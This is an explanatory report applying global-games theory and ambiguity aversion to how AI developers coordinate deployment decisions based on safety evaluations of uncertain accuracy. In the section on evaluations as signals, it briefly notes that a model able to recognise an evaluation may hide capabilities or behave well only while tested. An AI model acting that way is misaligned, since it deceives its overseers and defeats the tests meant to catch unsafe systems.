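# Global games with ambiguous signals and the coordination of AI deployment decisions

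## The coordination problem and the ideas needed to study it

Before an AI model reaches its users, the developer decides whether to release it, an outside evaluator may have to decide whether to clear it, and companies and public agencies decide whether to adopt it. Each party's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and much of their evidence comes from safety tests whose reliability nobody knows well. The practical question is what these parties will do, and whether doubt about the tests makes deployment more or less likely.

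Economists study such problems with global games, which are coordination games in which each player sees a private, noisy signal of the facts that affect everyone's payoff. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the idea in 1993, and later authors used it to explain currency attacks and creditors' refusals to roll over loans. In the standard theory, the amount of noise is known, and there is only one equilibrium if private signals are precise enough. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, made the amount of noise unknown and found that, under certain conditions, this also leaves only one equilibrium where signals known to be poor would leave several.

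Neither result is about AI. This report extends the economic literature to AI deployment, and the economists are not responsible for that extension. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* comes fairly close to this application. It models two competing labs, each with a private warning system, but it studies when a lab will act on a warning or disclose it to a suspicious rival.

### Two developers, two equilibria

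Suppose that developers A and B have each finished a model of the same new kind and must choose between deploying it and holding back. The state, θ, is how safe models of this kind are, with higher values meaning safer, and l is the share of the other players who deploy. Each developer has one rival, so l is 0 or 1. Holding back always gives a payoff of 0. Deploying gives θ + l − 1, a formula that Ui uses for investors. It might suit developers too, partly because a firm that releases alone takes all of the scrutiny and blame, while firms that release together share them. With θ = 0.6, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

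| | B deploys | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys** | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.4, 0 |
| **A holds back** | 0, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both developers deploying is one, since a developer that switched to holding back would drop from 0.6 to 0. Both holding back is another, since a developer that switched to deploying would drop from 0 to −0.4. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that maps AI risks onto simple two-player games, includes it among six canonical forms. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict the other's choice.

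A's best choice depends on its guess about what B will do. If A thinks that B will deploy with probability p, A expects 0.6p − 0.4(1 − p) = p − 0.4 from deploying, and so deploys when p is above 0.4. Actions like this, which become more attractive to each player as more of the others take them, are called strategic complements. But B is reasoning about A in the same way, so A's guess has to rest on a guess about B's guess, and the payoffs in the table don't determine what either player should guess.

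Better information about the model would not break it either. If both developers know θ, and each knows that the other knows it, the same two equilibria exist for every value between 0 and 1. Only above 1 does deploying pay regardless of the rival, and only below 0 does holding back. So an analyst who learns that θ has risen from 0.1 to 0.9 still cannot say, from equilibrium reasoning alone, that deployment has become more likely. (A further equilibrium has both developers randomise, deploying with probability 1 − θ. It is no help: it implies that they deploy safer models less often, and a slight tilt in either one's expectations pushes both away from it.)

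Some leaders of AI companies talk as if they face a game like this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In the paper's model, two firms advance a technology, and each advance raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. When that risk is small relative to the profit from advancing, a firm keeps advancing whatever its rival does. The firms face a coordination problem only when the risk is large, because each then wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

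*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) quantifies a similar boundary. Two companies each develop either always safely or always unsafely. Two safe companies earn 59 each, and a safe company facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. An unsafe company that escapes disaster earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one. At a 70% risk of disaster, the unsafe company's expected payoffs are about 36 and 20, so each company does best by matching its rival, and all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria. This holds for risks between roughly 52% and 92%. Below that range only all-unsafe is an equilibrium, and above it only all-safe is. Whether developers have a coordination problem therefore depends on the risk of disaster, which safety tests are supposed to measure.

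The details of the model matter too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that stop can never restart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms pause and resume, and describes a pattern of play in which two tied firms pause while their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold and race once their capabilities are well above it. This is almost the opposite of stopping together when the risk is high.

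These models, like most of the recent public gestures, are about developing AI rather than releasing it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, offered a starting point for shared safety standards. Statements like these are decent evidence that the labs watch one another, but much weaker evidence about their payoffs, because a firm that would race regardless also has reason to say it would stop if the others did.

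### Safety evaluations as signals

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether, under stated conditions, a model can do or tends to do a specified harmful thing, such as breaking into a computer network, helping a novice make a pathogen, or deceiving its operator. The result may be a score or a pass or fail. In global-games terms, the result is a signal of θ, and it is private if only the party that ran the test sees it.

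A test result can mislead because of sampling noise. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every thousand runs on average, and testers run it 500 times. The chance that they see no dangerous behavior is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. With 3,000 runs, it falls to 5%. Testers can calculate the chance of this error in advance and reduce it by running more tests.

Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. A virology exam may accurately measure what a model knows about viruses but be a poor guide to whether a beginner using the model could grow anything in a laboratory. A model that can distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use may also hide an ability during the evaluation, or behave well then and badly in ordinary use. In that case, even a perfectly designed set of questions would measure only how the model behaves when it is being evaluated.

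How often these last two failures occur is an empirical question. They matter for the theory because testers can quantify sampling noise but may have no agreed number for these failures. A test with large but calculable error gives a low-quality signal. A test gives an ambiguous-quality signal when nobody is sure whether its error is small or large.

### Risk and ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) used thought experiments to argue that this difference affects how people choose. In one of them, an urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and a second urn holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the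 urn with known contents.

No single probability fits these choices. Someone who prefers betting on black from the known urn to betting on black from the unknown one must think that black has a chance below one half in the unknown urn. The same preference for red implies that red's chance there is also below one half, but the two chances must add up to one. The known urn involves risk, where the player has a definite probability, while the unknown urn involves ambiguity, where the player has only a range. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) quotes Ellsberg, who tied ambiguity to the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". Safety evaluations can fall short on all four.

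Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, proposed a rule that does fit the choices. The player holds a set C of probability distributions, called multiple priors, instead of one. The player works out the expected utility of an action under every prior in the set and scores the action by the lowest:

score(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

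where f is the action and u the utility of its outcome. The player then takes the action with the highest score, hence the name maxmin expected utility. Another urn of Ellsberg's, which Machina and Siniscalchi work through, shows the rule in use. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0.

| Bet wins on | Possible chance of winning | Maxmin score |
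|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The scores match what people tend to choose, which is red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow. The rule scores the bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and the bet on red or yellow as if all 60 unknown balls were black. A maxmin player therefore evaluates each action under the prior that is worst for that action, rather than applying a single pessimistic belief to all of them. Holding back in the developers' table has a payoff that never varies, so its score is the same under every prior, and more ambiguity can lower only the score of deploying.

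Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preference. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, a player who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the 90-ball urn, bets on black and on yellow each score 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3 however many of the unknown balls are black. The player values the coin toss because it hedges against the unknown split.

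How pessimistic maxmin is depends on the set of priors, though a common complaint is that it is absurdly pessimistic. Ellsberg suggested weighting a best estimate against the worst case according to one's confidence in the estimate, and Machina and Siniscalchi point out that this is maxmin with a smaller set of priors. A more serious worry is that results that depend on maxmin may not carry over to rival models of ambiguity aversion, some of which also give weight to the best case, and economists have not settled on one model.

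### Learning from a test of unknown accuracy

A player with many priors also needs a rule for updating them on new information. Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule to each prior in the set and keeps all the resulting posteriors. *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) sets out this rule for games in which each player has private information.

Take a model that is safe with probability one half. A test gives the right verdict, pass for a safe model and fail for an unsafe one, with probability q, and all that anyone knows about q is that it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is safe after a pass is

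0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

and after a fail it is 1 − q. So a pass leaves the probability of safety anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and a fail leaves it anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. Before the test everyone had a definite figure of one half. The test has moved that figure in an informative direction and has also turned it into a range.

Leaving other players aside, suppose that deploying gains 1 if the model is safe and loses 2 if it is unsafe. If the probability of safety is s, the expected payoff is 3s − 2, so deploying is worthwhile only if s is at least two thirds. After a pass, someone who settles on q = 0.75 expects 0.25 and deploys. A maxmin player assumes the lowest value in the range, s = 0.6, which gives a payoff of −0.2, and does not deploy. After a fail, the worst case for deploying is a test that is right nine times in ten. This player therefore treats a pass as if the test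 were weak and a fail as if it were strong. Epstein and Schneider (2004), in *Ambiguity, Information Quality and Asset Pricing*, describe the same asymmetry among investors, who in their model respond more to bad news of uncertain quality than to good.

The maximum-likelihood rule, an alternative to prior-by-prior updating, keeps only the priors that made the observed result most probable. In the example the two rules agree, because a pass has probability one half whatever q is. They differ if the model was initially 80% likely to be safe. Prior-by-prior updating then gives a range from 0.86 to 0.97 after a pass. The maximum-likelihood rule keeps only q = 0.9, under which a pass was most likely, and gives 0.97. It thus treats a pass that everybody expected as proof that the test is accurate, which seems a poor way to interpret safety evaluations.

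As Machina and Siniscalchi show, a player who updates prior by prior may make a plan before the evidence arrives and no longer want to follow it afterwards. Kajii and Ui accept this drawback and require only that each action be best once the player has seen the signal. That seems reasonable for deployment, since the developer normally decides after seeing the results.

The unknown accuracy matters a second time when A has a rival, B, because it also affects how likely A thinks B is to deploy. Suppose A and B run separate tests with the same accuracy q and independent errors. If A sees a pass, the probability that B also saw one is q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.52 when q is 0.6 and 0.82 when q is 0.9. So even if A were certain that B deploys after a pass and holds back after a fail, A would know only a range for the chance that B deploys. Ui calls this doubt about others' actions strategic ambiguity.

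### Uniqueness, selection and welfare

Whether a game has a single equilibrium, which equilibrium it is, and whether it is a good one are separate questions. A single equilibrium makes behaviour predictable but does not guarantee a good outcome. In that equilibrium, everyone might hold back a safe model or deploy an unsafe one.

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, and learns of a stop only after a delay. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, so the theory does not predict which will happen. At low levels of trust, the prediction is definite because every equilibrium ends in disaster.

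Whether an equilibrium is good also depends on whose payoffs count. In the developers' table, A and B each get 0.6 if both deploy and nothing if both hold back, so they should prefer that both deploy. If the two releases together lower the public's payoff by 1.5, which the table leaves out, the total is −0.3, and the equilibrium both developers prefer is worse for the developers and the public combined.

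## Theory: how signals of known quality select one outcome

The two developers of the previous section had two equilibria because each knew θ and knew that the other knew it. Suppose instead that each runs its own safety evaluation and sees only its own result. Developer i's private signal is

x_i = θ + ε_i

where the error ε_i has a normal distribution with mean 0 and precision ξ. The errors are independent, and everyone knows ξ. Below, σ = 1/√ξ is the standard deviation of the error. Deploying still pays θ + l − 1 and holding back still pays 0.

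Assume for now that nobody has any other evidence, so that every value of θ seemed equally likely before the tests. Economists call this a flat prior. A developer with signal x then expects θ to be x. It also expects its rival's signal to be x on average, with a standard deviation of √2σ, since both results contain error. If the rival deploys only when its signal is above a cutoff k, the chance that it holds back is Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected payoff from deploying is therefore

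x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ))

If both developers use the same cutoff k, a developer whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent between the two actions. At x = k, the rival's signal is equally likely to be above or below the cutoff, so the expected payoff is k − 1/2. Setting this to zero gives an equilibrium cutoff of 1/2, however noisy the tests are.

The cutoff is also the same for any number of players, as *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) explains. With five developers and a flat prior, a developer cannot infer from its own result where that result ranks among the five. A developer whose result is at the cutoff therefore assigns probability 1/5 to each possible number of rivals deploying, from zero to four, so the average share of rivals deploying is again 1/2. With a very large number of players, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

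A developer can therefore find its equilibrium action by estimating θ from its own result, treating every possible share of rivals deploying as equally likely, and choosing the better action. This belief about shares is wrong away from the cutoff, since a developer with an excellent result should expect most of its rivals to have good results too, but it still leads to the right choice.

### Deleting strategies from both ends

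There could still be other equilibria in which players use more complicated rules. To exclude them, game theorists delete dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. They then look for strategies that have become dominated as a result.

Let σ be 0.5. A developer holds back if its signal is below 0 and deploys if its signal is above 1, whatever it expects its rival to do. Each developer can work this out about the other, so the most encouraging rival it can expect is one that deploys at every signal above 0. Suppose the developer's own signal is 0.2. The chance that the rival's signal is below 0 is about 39%, so even against this rival the expected payoff from deploying is 0.2 − 0.39, or −0.19. The expected payoff stays negative for every signal up to 0.324. Both developers can work that out as well, so the most encouraging rival they can expect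 now deploys only at signals above 0.324. Repeating the argument raises this threshold further. The same reasoning, starting from 1, lowers the signal above which a developer always deploys.

| Round | Holds back at every signal below | Deploys at every signal above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 0.477 | 0.523 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.508 |

The two bounds converge to 1/2, leaving only the cutoff strategy. The process is slower with more accurate tests, because a developer with a signal of 0.2 is then fairly sure that its rival's signal is not below 0. At σ = 0.05, the lower bound has reached only 0.26 by the fifth round. It eventually reaches 1/2, but the developers have to think through many more layers of each other's reasoning unless they take the shortcut. Laboratory experiments are needed to determine whether real people end up near the cutoff.

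The deletion also needs a starting point at each end of the signal range. There must be models so safe that a developer would release one even if no one else did, and models so dangerous that it would hold back even if everyone else deployed. The second condition is the doubtful one for AI. If developers would match their rivals' releases however bad the test results were, the deletion cannot start at the lower end, and deploying at every signal is an equilibrium.

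### What the single equilibrium is like

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant outcome remains as the noise in the players' signals vanishes. In the developers' game, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a rival who is equally likely to deploy or hold back. That action is deploying at θ = 0.6, the value in the earlier table, but holding back at θ = 0.4, even though each developer would earn 0.4 if both deployed. Joint deployment is better for the developers whenever θ is above 0, so for values between 0 and 1/2 they pass up a gain because neither can count on the other to deploy.

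Even with a single equilibrium, the players may choose different actions. At θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, each developer deploys with probability Φ(0.2), or 58%, and only one deploys about 49% of the time. If σ falls to 0.05, this happens less than 5% of the time.

Uniqueness helps economists mainly by letting them predict what a policy would do. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, used it to relate attacks to the cost of speculative trading and the amount of money ready to move. In the developers' game, a charge of 0.1 for releasing a model raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6. If everyone knew θ, the same charge would only move the range of θ with two equilibria from 0–1 to 0.1–1.1. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the currency result to a broader class of probability distributions. They also found that the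 equilibrium remains unique even with sunspots, which are random events that don't affect payoffs but that players might use to coordinate.

### Evidence that everyone shares

A flat prior is unrealistic, since developers read the same research and the same published test results. Suppose that this shared evidence gives θ a normal distribution with mean y and precision η. A developer with signal x now expects θ to be a weighted average, (ηy + ξx)/(η + ξ). Let p be the value of this expectation at which a developer is indifferent. In *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, Morris and Shin (2001) show that p must solve

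p = Φ(√γ (p − y)), where γ = η²(η + ξ) / (ξ(η + 2ξ))

The right-hand side is the chance that a given rival holds back. Plotted against p, it is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π, the slope never exceeds 1, so the curve crosses the 45-degree line only once and there is one equilibrium. If γ is larger, there are several equilibria for some values of y. Ui restates the condition as a minimum for the precision of private signals:

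ξ* = η(η − 2π + √(η² + 12πη + 4π²)) / 8π

| Precision of shared evidence, η | Private precision must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 6.95 |
| 16 | 25.3 |

The precision that private signals need to leave only one equilibrium grows faster than the precision of the shared evidence. Private signals can be less precise than the shared evidence while η is below about 9.4, but must be more precise than it above that value.

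Extra equilibria appear when private precision is too low. With η = 2, y = 1/2 and a private precision of 0.37, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87. A developer whose expectation is only 0.13 must have seen a result far worse than the shared evidence suggested. It will attribute much of the difference to bad luck on its own test, and so expect its rivals to have seen better results. If they all use 0.13 as their cutoff, it thinks that each of them deploys with probability 0.87, so its own expected payoff from deploying is 0.13 + 0.87 − 1 = 0. This very permissive cutoff is therefore an equilibrium. The very strict cutoff of 0.87 is also an equilibrium, because a developer at that cutoff expects its rivals to have seen worse results. Under a flat prior, neither would be an equilibrium, because a developer would have no reason to think that its own result was unusually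 bad or good.

Publishing a safety evaluation can therefore make developers' decisions harder for an analyst to predict, even though every developer learns more about θ. Suppose η is 2 and ξ is 1, so that there is one equilibrium. An outside evaluator then publishes a report with precision 2, which raises η to 4. If the combined shared estimate is still 1/2, there are now three equilibria, with cutoffs of roughly 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95.

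Shared evidence has an outsized effect even when the equilibrium is unique. Morris and Shin measure this effect with a publicity multiplier, which is how far a private signal must move to offset a change in the public signal, divided by how far it would have to move if the public signal mattered only as information about θ. With η = 2, ξ = 1 and y = 1/2, the multiplier is about 4.4. A published result that looks slightly bad makes a developer slightly more worried about the model and much more worried that others will hold back.

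They cite Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising as indirect evidence. Chwe found that advertisers pay a premium for a large audience when their customers care what other people buy, as they do with computers or beer but not batteries. This finding fits the theory but is not a direct test of it.

When developers run separate tests built from the same bank of questions, their errors partly overlap. The shared error moves all the results together, so a developer with a bad result has less reason to expect that its rivals saw better ones. In the three-equilibrium example above, the extra equilibria disappear if the total error on each test stays the same but more than about 22% of its variance is common to all the tests. They return if the errors coincide completely, because the developers are then all looking at one public result, as when everyone reads the same report. But overlap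 also makes it more likely that every developer deploys the same unsafe model at once.

### Few developers, unequal evidence

So far, all players have had equally good tests. In practice, a model's developer may know a great deal about it, while a company deciding whether to adopt it sees little more than a pass or a fail. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies the same two-player game with this kind of unequal information.

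In their simplest example, θ is equally likely to be −1, 2 or some value between 1/2 and 1, say 0.6. One player knows θ. The other sees only a signal, which is always bad when θ is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when it is 0.6. Deleting dominated strategies again leaves one equilibrium, in which the uninformed player deploys only after a good signal and the informed player deploys at 0.6 and at 2. Both players earn the same at −1 and at 2. At 0.6, the informed player deploys alone half the time and earns 0.1 on average, while the uninformed player never deploys alone and earns 0.3 on average.

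The better-informed player can do worse than its rival, because it knows the state but not what its rival has seen. Awaya and Krishna extend this result to a continuous θ, provided that the prior is widely spread and there is a sharp pass mark between 1/2 and 1. If the pass mark is below 1/2, the informed player does better than its rival. These results compare the two players and don't imply that the informed one would gain by forgetting what it knows.

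Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2024), in *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, ask what happens when players' information becomes more alike in games where one player's effort can also replace another's. Two partners each decide whether to work on a project that may or may not be worth finishing. It gets finished for certain if both work, and with probability q if one does. A partner who has seen a good signal works if

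(1 − q) × P(other saw good) + q × P(other saw bad)

is at least the cost of working. Let the cost be 0.5, and let more similar information raise the chance that the other partner also saw a good signal from 0.4 to 0.7. If q is 0.2, the expression rises from 0.44 to 0.62 and the partner starts working. If q is 0.8, it falls from 0.56 to 0.38 and the partner stops, expecting the other to do the job. Their game can have several equilibria, and the result concerns the one with the most participation. It matters for AI wherever one developer's costly safety work can stand in for another's. In the linear game nobody can free-ride in this way, since holding back pays 0 whatever the others do.

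### Would other small doubts select something else?

Private noise is only one way to depart from the assumption that everyone knows θ. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* proves that other departures, just as small by its measure, can select any action that survived deletion in the original game.

One of their examples is the e-mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989. With the two developers as players, θ is either 0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability, and only A learns which. If it is 0.4, A's computer automatically notifies B's, B's confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on, but each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. If B receives nothing, it believes there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4, and holds back. If A has sent one message and heard nothing,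 it believes there is a two-thirds chance that B received nothing. A's expected payoff from deploying is then at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so A holds back too. The same reasoning applies at every later stage, so both hold back however many confirmations they have exchanged.

If we replace −0.4 with 1.2, the same steps show that both developers always deploy. After ten confirmations, the two versions are almost impossible to tell apart because in each, θ is 0.4, both developers know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on through many layers. An analyst who could observe only the first few layers could not tell which outcome to predict.

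Shared evidence can do the same thing. Suppose that private and shared evidence both become extremely precise, with ξ growing in proportion to η² so that γ stays below 2π. In the limit, developers ignore y when they estimate θ but still use it to guess what others will do. In the version that Weinstein and Yildiz take from Morris and Shin, the cutoff is about 0.95 if y is 0 and about 0.05 if y is 1. Developers therefore withhold a model with θ = 0.6 if y is 0 and release it if y is 1.

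One reply uses the standard of Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, who judged whether two games are close by the probabilities before any signal arrives. By that standard, neither e-mail game is close to one in which θ is certain to be 0.4, because each starts with an even chance that θ has another value. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that, by this standard, a nearby game can select holding back, the risk-dominant action at 0.4, but none selects deploying. The other reply, in Penta's *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (2013), is that Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem relaxes essentially every assumption the players share about payoffs, which is a needlessly demanding test in many settings.

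For AI, the first reply is only as good as the developers' knowledge of their tests. Weinstein and Yildiz accept the standard approach, in which players receive signals from a process whose probabilities everybody knows. A test comes close to that if its only flaw is sampling noise, but not if it may be measuring the wrong thing.

### When the players' own behaviour becomes a signal

The uniqueness condition treats the precision of shared evidence as fixed while private signals improve. Andrew Atkeson questioned this assumption in a comment published with Morris and Shin's 2001 paper. Atkeson imagined a crowd deciding whether to riot while watching the price of an asset whose payout depends on the riot. If the price reflected what everyone privately knew, each person could infer the outcome from it and ignore their own signal.

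Angeletos and Werning (2004) show in *Crises and Prices* that the problem remains even when the price is a noisy guide. Their players decide whether to attack something like a currency peg, and the attack succeeds if the share attacking exceeds the peg's strength. With fixed public information, there is one equilibrium if and only if σ_x ≤ √(2π) σ_z², where σ_x is the private noise and σ_z the public noise, so accurate enough private signals guarantee a single equilibrium. But when the public information is a price, players with better private information trade on it more aggressively, which makes the price more informative. In the paper's main model, σ_z is the noise in the price and is proportional to σ_x². Halving the private noise therefore cuts σ_z² to a sixteenth, so the condition fails and there are several equilibria once private signals are accurate enough.

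Another version of the model has no financial market. Players instead see a noisy public indicator of how many others are attacking, and there are still several equilibria if σ_ε² σ_x is below about 0.40, where σ_ε is the noise in the indicator. AI developers are in a similar position when they watch one another's launches.

Uniqueness survives in some of their cases. If trading costs limit how strongly people act on their information, and the asset's payout depends only on the peg's strength, the price can never become very precise, and accurate private signals again select one equilibrium. Requiring some players to move before there is anything to observe also helps preserve uniqueness. With σ_ε = 1 and σ_x = 0.3, their conditions guarantee one equilibrium if at least a quarter of the players move first, and several if fewer than about an eighth do.

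Those fractions come from a model with a very large number of players, so they are at best suggestive for four or five AI companies. Companies launch in sequence, and the first has no rival's launch to observe, which favours a unique equilibrium. But launches are highly visible, and the less noise there is in what later companies observe, the harder it is to get a unique equilibrium.

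## Theory: what changes when signal quality is ambiguous

In the previous section's games, everyone knows how noisy the tests are. Ui instead gives the players only a range for the accuracy of their signals. The players follow maxmin expected utility and update prior by prior.

### Pass, fail and an unknown accuracy

Ui's opening example has very many players and a state that is good or bad with equal probability. Deploying yields 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and holding back yields 0. Deployment succeeds only if the state is good and more than two thirds of the players deploy. This might describe a new kind of AI product that customers and insurers accept only once most vendors sell it. Each developer runs its own test, which is correct with probability q, independently of the others.

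Suppose everyone knows that q is 0.6. If all developers deploy regardless of their results, deployment succeeds in the good state. A developer that has seen a fail gives the good state a probability of 0.4 and expects a payoff of 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it deploys. A developer that has seen a pass expects a higher payoff and also deploys. Everyone deploying is therefore an equilibrium. Nobody deploying is also an equilibrium, because a developer that deploys alone always fails. Deploying only after a pass is not an equilibrium, because only 60% of developers would see a pass in the good state, which is too few for deployment to succeed.

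Now suppose everyone knows that q is 0.9. A developer that sees a fail expects 2 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.7 even if all the others deploy, so it doesn't deploy, and everyone deploying is no longer an equilibrium. Deploying only after a pass is now an equilibrium, since 90% of developers see a pass in the good state and each of them expects 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

| Rule that everyone follows | q known to be 0.6 | q known to be 0.9 | q anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 |
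|---|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | Equilibrium | No | No |
| Deploy only after a pass | No | Equilibrium | No |
| Never deploy | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

If developers know only that q lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the last rule is the only one that remains. After a fail, the worst case for deploying is an accurate test, with q at 0.9. The score is then −0.7 even if all the others deploy, so every developer with a fail holds back. A developer with a pass can work this out, so it expects at most a fraction q of its rivals to deploy in the good state. Its worst case is a q of 0.6, where deployment fails in both states and the score is −1, so it holds back too.

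This developer holds back because it is unsure how many others have seen a pass. At q = 0.6, a pass still makes the good state more likely than not, and the expected payoff from deploying would be 0.8 if the developer could rely on the others to deploy. Ui lets q lie anywhere between one half and 1 and gets the same outcome, which holds for any range whose lower end is at most two thirds and whose upper end is above two thirds.

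Developers are worse off when they don't know q. If they know q is 0.6 and all of them deploy, they earn 0.5 each on average. If they know q is 0.9 and follow their own results, they earn 0.85 each. If they don't know q, they earn nothing, whatever its true value.

A player who knows the facts can also be unsure how others will act. Kajii and Ui imagine two investors waiting for a firm's rating, from 1 (best) to 4. Both think that a rating of 1 or 2 has probability one half, but neither can divide that half between the two ratings. The first investor can tell in advance whether the rating will be 1, and the second can tell whether it will be 4. If the rating will be 1, the first investor knows it. The second knows only that it will not be 4 and has a range of beliefs about the other three ratings, so the first still has to guess how the second will act. A developer that knows its own model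 thoroughly is in the same position if its rivals or customers have only a test of unknown accuracy.

### The cutoff when precision is a range

In the linear game, deploying pays θ + l − 1, and shared evidence gives θ a normal distribution with mean y and precision η. Let the precision of private signals, ξ, now be anything from a lowest to a highest value. Consider a developer with signal x whose rivals deploy if their signals are above k. If the precision is ξ, this developer expects θ to be

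m = (ηy + ξx) / (η + ξ)

It expects a rival's signal to be m as well, with variance s² = 1/(η + ξ) + 1/ξ. Its expected payoff from deploying is m − Φ((k − m)/s). It works this out for every ξ in the range and takes the lowest answer as its score. An equilibrium cutoff is a signal k at which that score is exactly zero when x = k:

min over ξ of [m − Φ((k − m)/s)] = 0, with x = k

When signal precision is unknown, we have to state the cutoff as a value of the signal. In the previous section we could also state it as an expected value of θ, but a signal of unknown precision doesn't determine a single expectation.

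The highest solution is the largest of the highest equilibrium cutoffs for each known precision. At that signal, the precision that produced the cutoff gives an expected payoff of zero, and no other precision gives a negative one, because the signal is at or above all of their cutoffs. The lowest payoff is therefore zero, as the equation requires. At any higher signal, every precision gives a positive payoff, so no equilibrium cutoff can be higher. If each precision alone would leave just one equilibrium, so does the whole range, because at any signal below the largest cutoff, the precision that produced that cutoff gives a negative payoff, which makes the lowest payoff negative.

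The table gives cutoffs for η = 2.

| Mean of shared evidence, y | ξ known to be 1 | ξ known to be 2 | ξ known to be 4 | ξ anywhere from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.29 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Whether low quality and ambiguous quality have the same effect depends on y. Before any test, a developer that thinks every share of rivals deploying equally likely expects y − 1/2 from deploying. The better action on that reckoning is the ex-ante Laplacian action, which is deploying if y is above 1/2 and holding back if y is below it. Tests known to be poor push developers towards the ex-ante Laplacian action. Ambiguity pushes them towards the constant-payoff action, the one whose payoff depends on neither θ nor the other players, which in this game is holding back. (Economists call it a safe action, which has nothing to do with AI safety.)

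At y = 0.6, then, lower precision and ambiguity have opposite effects on deployment. If ξ is known to be 2, a developer deploys 64% of the time. Lowering the known precision to 1 raises this rate to 77%. If the true precision stays at 2 but developers know only that it is between 1 and 4, the rate falls to 59%. At y = 0.4, both changes reduce deployment, from 36% to 23% with the lower precision and to 19% with the ambiguous precision.

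The worst-case precision differs between the rows. At y = 0.6 the cutoff is below the mean of the shared evidence, so a signal at the cutoff is bad news, and the developer evaluates deployment as if the test were precise. At y = 0.4 the cutoff is above the mean, and the developer discounts the good news as if the test were imprecise. Epstein and Schneider had already described this asymmetry for investors, and the published version of their paper (2008) adds that doubt about the quality of information can hold down an asset's price for a long time even though nothing has happened to the asset. Similarly, at y = 0.4, deployment falls by almost half when confidence in the test weakens, even though the models and the test's real accuracy have not changed. Unlike the investors in that theory, developers are also reassessing what other developers will do.

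None of this happens in the linear game if the prior is flat, because the cutoff is 1/2 at every precision. Ambiguity about precision matters here only because it changes how much weight players give a private result relative to the evidence everyone shares.

### When ambiguity removes equilibria

Poor private tests can leave several equilibria, as the previous section showed. Ambiguity can reduce these to one, but only when y is on one side of 1/2.

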